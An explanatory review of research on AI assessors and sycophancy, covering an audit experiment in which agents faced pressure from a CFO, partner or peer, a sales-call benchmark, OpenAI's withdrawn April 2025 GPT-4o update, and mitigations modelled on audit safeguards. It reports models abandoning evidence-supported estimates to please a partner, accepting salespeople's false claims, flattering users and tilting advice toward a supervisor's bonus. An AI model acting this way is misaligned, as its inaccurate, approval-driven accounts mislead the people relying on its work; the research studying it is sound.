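Each agent worked for Jordan Lee, a fictional senior associate who had delegated some analytical procedures to it and relied on the results. Nine models estimated six balances, including a warranty reserve. Every case had the same structure as the allowance case, in that management gave two explanations and only one had documents. The instructions did not mention pressure or independence, or explain how to treat an undocumented claim.

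Wang ran each case eight times on each model, and the models reached the supported estimate in 371 of the 432 runs. The analysis covers only those 371, so every objection disputed a figure that the evidence supported. The engagement partner, a fellow senior associate or the client's CFO called the estimate too high or too low and asked the agent to reconsider, without giving a reason. For comparison, Wang continued the same runs with a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate.

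The table shows how often the agents moved their estimates by more than $110,000 in the direction the sender wanted. It leaves out IBM's Granite 4.2 30B, which reached the supported estimate in only 16 of its 48 runs.

| Message | Six GPT-6 and Claude models | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFO wants a lower estimate | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Peer wants a lower estimate | 1% | 11% | 35% |
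| Partner wants a lower estimate | 2% | 100% | 90% |
| CFO wants a higher estimate | 4% | 92% | 4% |
| Peer wants a higher estimate | 19% | 100% | 50% |
| Partner wants a higher estimate | 25% | 100% | 92% |
| Neutral request (estimate rose anyway) | 4% | 0% | 0% |

A lower reserve raises profit, so the first row matters most to investors. Across all nine models, the CFO's request for a lower estimate succeeded in 2 of 371 runs, neither of them with a GPT-6 or Claude model. Gemma and Qwen, two smaller models whose weights anyone can download, usually did what the partner wanted, whether that was a higher or a lower estimate.

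The upward moves are also unsupported concessions, even though they look prudent. In the warranty case the evidence supported $1.93 million, and an agent that moved to $2.48 million would be ignoring a document the company had produced. A partner's comment is a good reason to recheck the file, but the file hadn't changed. A CFO who wanted a cookie-jar reserve would also ask for a higher figure, and Gemma agreed to that in 35 of 38 runs.

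Small changes in wording could have a large effect. When the partner simply disagreed, Qwen followed the partner in 91% of runs (87 of 96). When the partner added a sentence giving the time and place of the next team meeting, the rate fell to 42%.

Wang also tested career inducements. In some messages the CFO said that the company would soon recruit an associate controller and that Lee would have a good chance if the audit went well. The agents then escalated the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 runs, against 40 of 742 when the CFO mentioned an office move instead. When the partner hinted at a promotion, the three GPT-6 models escalated in 72% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Both the CFO's and the partner's hints made the agents less likely to yield.

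Wang points out that the accountants' ethics code treats a job offer from a client as a threat to independence, but leaves the response to a superior's hint largely to the accountant. This fits the experiment's results, in which the models responded alike to the job offer but differed from one another on the hint, although the experiment wasn't designed to explain why.

Wang lists four limits: the study covered one auditing task, used mild pressure and inducements, tested each model in one version and configuration, and included no human auditors. The 371 runs also come from only six cases. In three of those, the GPT-6 and Claude models seldom raised their estimates for a colleague, while in the other three they did so in 30% to 58% of runs.

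The experiment has two further limits as evidence about AI assessors generally. Each agent faced only one objection, whereas the models in Tang and colleagues' persistence test often held out for several turns before giving way. None of the messages contained new evidence, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agents were open to it.

### When the claim is part of the evidence

A salesperson who wants a deal approved has much the same interest as a CFO who wants a low reserve. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) used 100 simulated sales calls to test how models handle a salesperson's claims. The model had to decide whether the customer was worth pursuing and, if not, whether the problem was the budget, the contact's authority to buy, the need for the product, or the timeline. The salesperson described the timeline as acceptable in every call and the budget as acceptable in 76.

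In 31 cases, a salesperson made a claim that contradicted the company's price list or installation policy. Seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted the false claim in 87% to 97% of these cases.

The models had read only the transcript, however. Without a price list or installation policy, they couldn't have known that an order was over budget. They could still have treated the claim as uncorroborated, as an auditor should, but their task was to identify the factors that failed, not the ones they couldn't check.

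Balakavi attributes this to persuasion rather than missing information, because the salesperson had claimed the opposite in 31 of the 35 genuine budget and timeline failures. That argument is weak because the salesperson made such claims in most calls, and a model without a price list might have cleared the same deals even if nobody had mentioned the budget. Only three failures came with no claim, too few for a comparison. Balakavi acknowledges that the study doesn't prove the claims caused the errors.

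Giving a model the records did not solve the problem. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, on all 100 calls.

| Method | Exactly the right factors | All the real problems, perhaps with false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the transcript | 41 | 58 |
| Model reads the transcript and the records | 18 | 67 |
| Model extracts the facts, code computes the verdict | 85 | 86 |

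Without the records, the model had accepted too much. With them, it found more of the real problems but also reported many that didn't exist, so a sales team that followed its advice would have turned away good customers.

In the third method, the model only had to find facts in the transcript, such as the products, the quantities and the customer's budget. Ordinary program code then applied the company's rules. In one example, a customer with $4,000 wants nine units within a day. The code multiplies nine by the list price of $599.99 to get $5,399.91, looks up the three-day installation time for nine units, and marks both the budget and the timeline as failed. It does not use the salesperson's assurance that the order fits the budget. On the 31 contradicted claims, this method caught 81% to 90%, depending on the model.

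To find out why it worked, Balakavi kept the extracted facts the same and changed only whether the model or code did the calculation. GPT-4o mini got 43 calls exactly right when it computed the budget and timeline itself and 85 when code did. GPT-5 got 64 and 81, and Claude Sonnet 5 got 76 and 80, a difference small enough to be chance. So code helps weaker models most, and the newest ones may gain little from it.

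The approach also needs an exact rule. Balakavi predicted in writing that it would reach at least 85% on a second task, checking price quotes against company regulations. It fell short because quotes that looked identical had different official answers, and no rule that Balakavi tried got more than about 68% of them right. Balakavi works for a company that sells software built this way, and the evidence comes from one synthetic benchmark.

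The result also depends on the inputs. In the earlier warranty calculation, code would have done the multiplication correctly but still produced management's figure, because it would have used the engineers' untested failure rate.

### Why the two results differ

Wang's agents almost never gave the CFO a lower figure, while Balakavi's models accepted nearly everything the salesperson claimed. One difference is that Wang's agents had already made an estimate from the evidence when the CFO objected, and the objection added no new evidence. The salesperson's claim was part of the evidence Balakavi's models used to form their first verdict.

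That can't be the whole explanation, because management's second item in Wang's case files was also an interested party's claim, and it was undocumented. The models accepted it and arrived at management's figure in only 36 of the 432 first estimates. Wang's files contained a document supporting one item but not the other. The sales transcript gave no such contrast, since nothing in it supported or contradicted what the salesperson said about price.

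The tasks and models differed too, so this explanation needs a direct test. A researcher could remove the documents from Wang's files and see whether the models start accepting both items. If they do, an agent that resists pressure from the CFO in a meeting could still begin with the wrong conclusion because the CFO's department prepared the file.

### The argument from auditors to AI

The case for expecting AI assessors to behave like auditors under client pressure has three premises:

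1. Assessors drift towards the people they assess when those people reward them.
2. Companies pay their own auditors.
3. Developers train AI models partly on users' approval.

If all three are true, auditors and AI assessors should both concede more than the evidence justifies.

The best test of the first premise comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire and pay auditors to measure their emissions. In the ordinary system, 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

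- They assigned the auditor, so the plant couldn't choose.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had another agency repeat some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, they linked the auditor's pay to accuracy.

Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Duflo and colleagues also found that the same auditors reported more truthful readings under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest auditors.

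This is strong evidence that incentives matter, but the four changes were made together, so the repeated measurements may have had more effect than the change in who paid. Gujarat was also an extreme case, because an audit there often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. In financial audits, local bonuses made partners more lenient but higher fees didn't, so the first premise is often true, but not always.

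The second premise is true, with the qualification that an audit committee usually stands between the auditor and the CFO.

OpenAI has confirmed the third. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like a reply among the signals used in training, along with correctness, safety and others. In an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company thinks this signal and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

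In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on approval produces this result and when it doesn't. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e* raised to the power *βr*, where *r* is the reward for the reply and *β* is the strength of the training. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

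Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the other 80%, and *β* is 1. If agreement scores one point higher than correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, and the share of agreeing replies rises to 40%. If correction scores one point higher, the share falls to 8%. Whether the share rises or falls therefore depends on which reply the raters prefer. If the model never agrees with the claim before training, the share stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoured agreement for a substantial fraction of the prompts they tested.

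In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an assistant's accuracy under pushback with how users rated it. They gave GPT-5.4 mini four personalities: one told to put accuracy first, an ordinary one, and two made deliberately agreeable. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss public policy or get feedback on an email. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the two agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

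So users seem to penalise firmness but not reward extra flattery, perhaps because the ordinary version was already agreeable enough. No participant had a grade or a refund at stake, and people with such stakes may judge a firm assistant more harshly.

The premises make concessions likely, but which side benefits depends on whose approval the agent has learned to seek. A student who argues with an AI grader is both its user and the person being assessed. In Wang's experiment, the user was Lee and the CFO was an outsider. An agent that had learned to please its user would therefore be expected to side with the audit firm over the client, which is roughly what the models did.

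So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, found a similar tendency without any pressure. They asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment, and varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. Cutting the investment could save the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive increased the recommended cut by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor.

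The difference between those increases is only suggestive (one-sided p = 0.065). Just five of the eight models, mostly older ones, clearly responded to the bonus when reporting to the chief executive. In a follow-up, the increase was 12.2% when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and 4.2% when it belonged to another executive, which is better evidence that the reporting line matters.

### What an AI assessor doesn't have to lose

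Even when the user is the person under assessment, pressure has to work differently on a model. The model earns no fee, has no career, and loses nothing if a student threatens to use another grader. The people whose ratings shaped it mostly have no part in the dispute. A model that gives in is therefore more likely to be following a learned habit than weighing the consequences as Yim's auditor does. Changing its training might help, but paying it from a different profit pool would make no sense because it isn't paid.

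The developer does have customers to keep. Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update, some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

A model without memory also has no relationship to protect. It can't become attached to a client over ten years or feel partly responsible for last year's waiver. Memory features partly change this. *PersistBench* (2026) tests what models do with stored information about users. Switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, though they still failed about 30% of the time. The AI model judging the responses could see the stored beliefs in both conditions, so it may have mistaken some coincidental agreement for sycophancy. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but reported no evidence of a broad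 increase.

Users of AI assessors can also start again more easily than CFOs can. A company can look for a more accommodating auditor, and Duflo and colleagues found signs of this in Gujarat, but changing auditors takes time and other people may ask why. A user can open a new conversation in seconds, and the model won't have a record of the last one. If an assessor wrongly gives way in 2% of conversations, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A low failure rate therefore offers less protection in a public chatbot than in an audit firm that keeps every answer. An organisation could remove this advantage by counting only the first verdict and one appeal.

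### Which audit protections have a tested counterpart

Some protections for auditors are easy to adapt to AI systems, but researchers have tested only some of the adapted versions, and not always under pushback.

| Protection for auditors | Possible AI counterpart | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Recording an estimate before meeting the CFO | The model records its claims before reading the complaint | Tested under pushback |
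| A reviewer who hasn't met the client | A fresh copy of the model without the biasing information | Tested |
| A reviewer from outside the team | A different model | Tested on finding errors, not on pushback |
| Clear accounting rules | Code that applies an exact policy | Tested on one task, failed on another |
| Ethics rules on conflicts of interest | An instruction that names the conflict | Tested on four models |
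| Rotation of auditors | A session without memory | Tested on five models |
| Pay that doesn't depend on the client | A training penalty for agreement | A mathematical proposal |
| Consulting the technical department | Someone who receives the model's escalations | A proposal |
| Playing the client's side beforehand | The model argues the user's case first | Only an idea |

Recording an estimate early, the practice in the first row, has better evidence for AI agents than for auditors, because none of the audit experiments isolated its effect. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had agents write a private list of their main claims, the checks behind each one and their confidence in it. The agents then read the user's complaint alongside this list and a rule for responding. Under the rule, they were to keep work they were confident in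 if the complaint was vague, and to investigate if the complaint was specific.

In one experiment, five Gemini models received complaints from users about finished reports and calculations. In most cases the work was sound and the user was mistaken, but in some the user pointed out a real flaw.

| When the agent recorded its claims | Sound drafts it spoiled | Flawed drafts it fixed |
|---|---|---|
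| Never | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| After reading the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Before reading the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

Most of the difference came from when the agent wrote the list. An agent that wrote it after reading the complaint tended to adopt the user's view in the list. This also helps explain why models in the study by Islam and colleagues often abandoned answers they had already written down. An answer alone doesn't show which parts the model had checked or what it should do about a vague complaint.

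Bui also tried telling models to be stubborn. With the strongest instructions, they resisted mistaken hints about as well as they did with the list, but only by rejecting more of the valid ones. The list could still preserve a mistake when a model held on to early confidence that was a guess. Bui, who works at Google, tested only Gemini models, and only with simulated users. Their mistaken complaints were usually short and vague, and real users can be more inventive.

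For the second row, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that could ask a fresh copy of themselves a question, leaving out information that might bias the answer. The models mostly deferred to the copy. They sometimes revealed the information they were supposed to withhold, such as by using "she" when the copy wasn't supposed to know a person's gender, and sometimes left out the question. A fresh copy may also reject good objections along with bad ones, as models did in Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparisons.

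A different model may catch different mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the outside model may simply have been a better reviewer. Song also lacked the raw output for the original model's reviews, which makes the baseline less certain.

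In So and Imas's study, the effect of the chief executive's bonus fell by 81% in the four models tested when the instructions named the bonus as a conflict of interest that must not affect the recommendation. A general request to disclose conflicts helped less. To write such a specific rule, an organisation has to know about the conflict in advance, which is easy with a bonus scheme and harder with a user whose motives are unknown.

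Training without the bias would address the cause more directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. Such a penalty is closer to the Gujarat experiment's change in how auditors were paid than to its checks on their readings.

Wang proposes a direct channel for models to escalate problems, and safeguards to stop users from switching off a model's resistance with a prompt, but tested neither. The channel seems worth having, because the agents often tried to refer the CFO's job offer to someone senior. It would need to reach someone outside the dispute, since reporting a partner's hint about promotion to that same partner would achieve very little.
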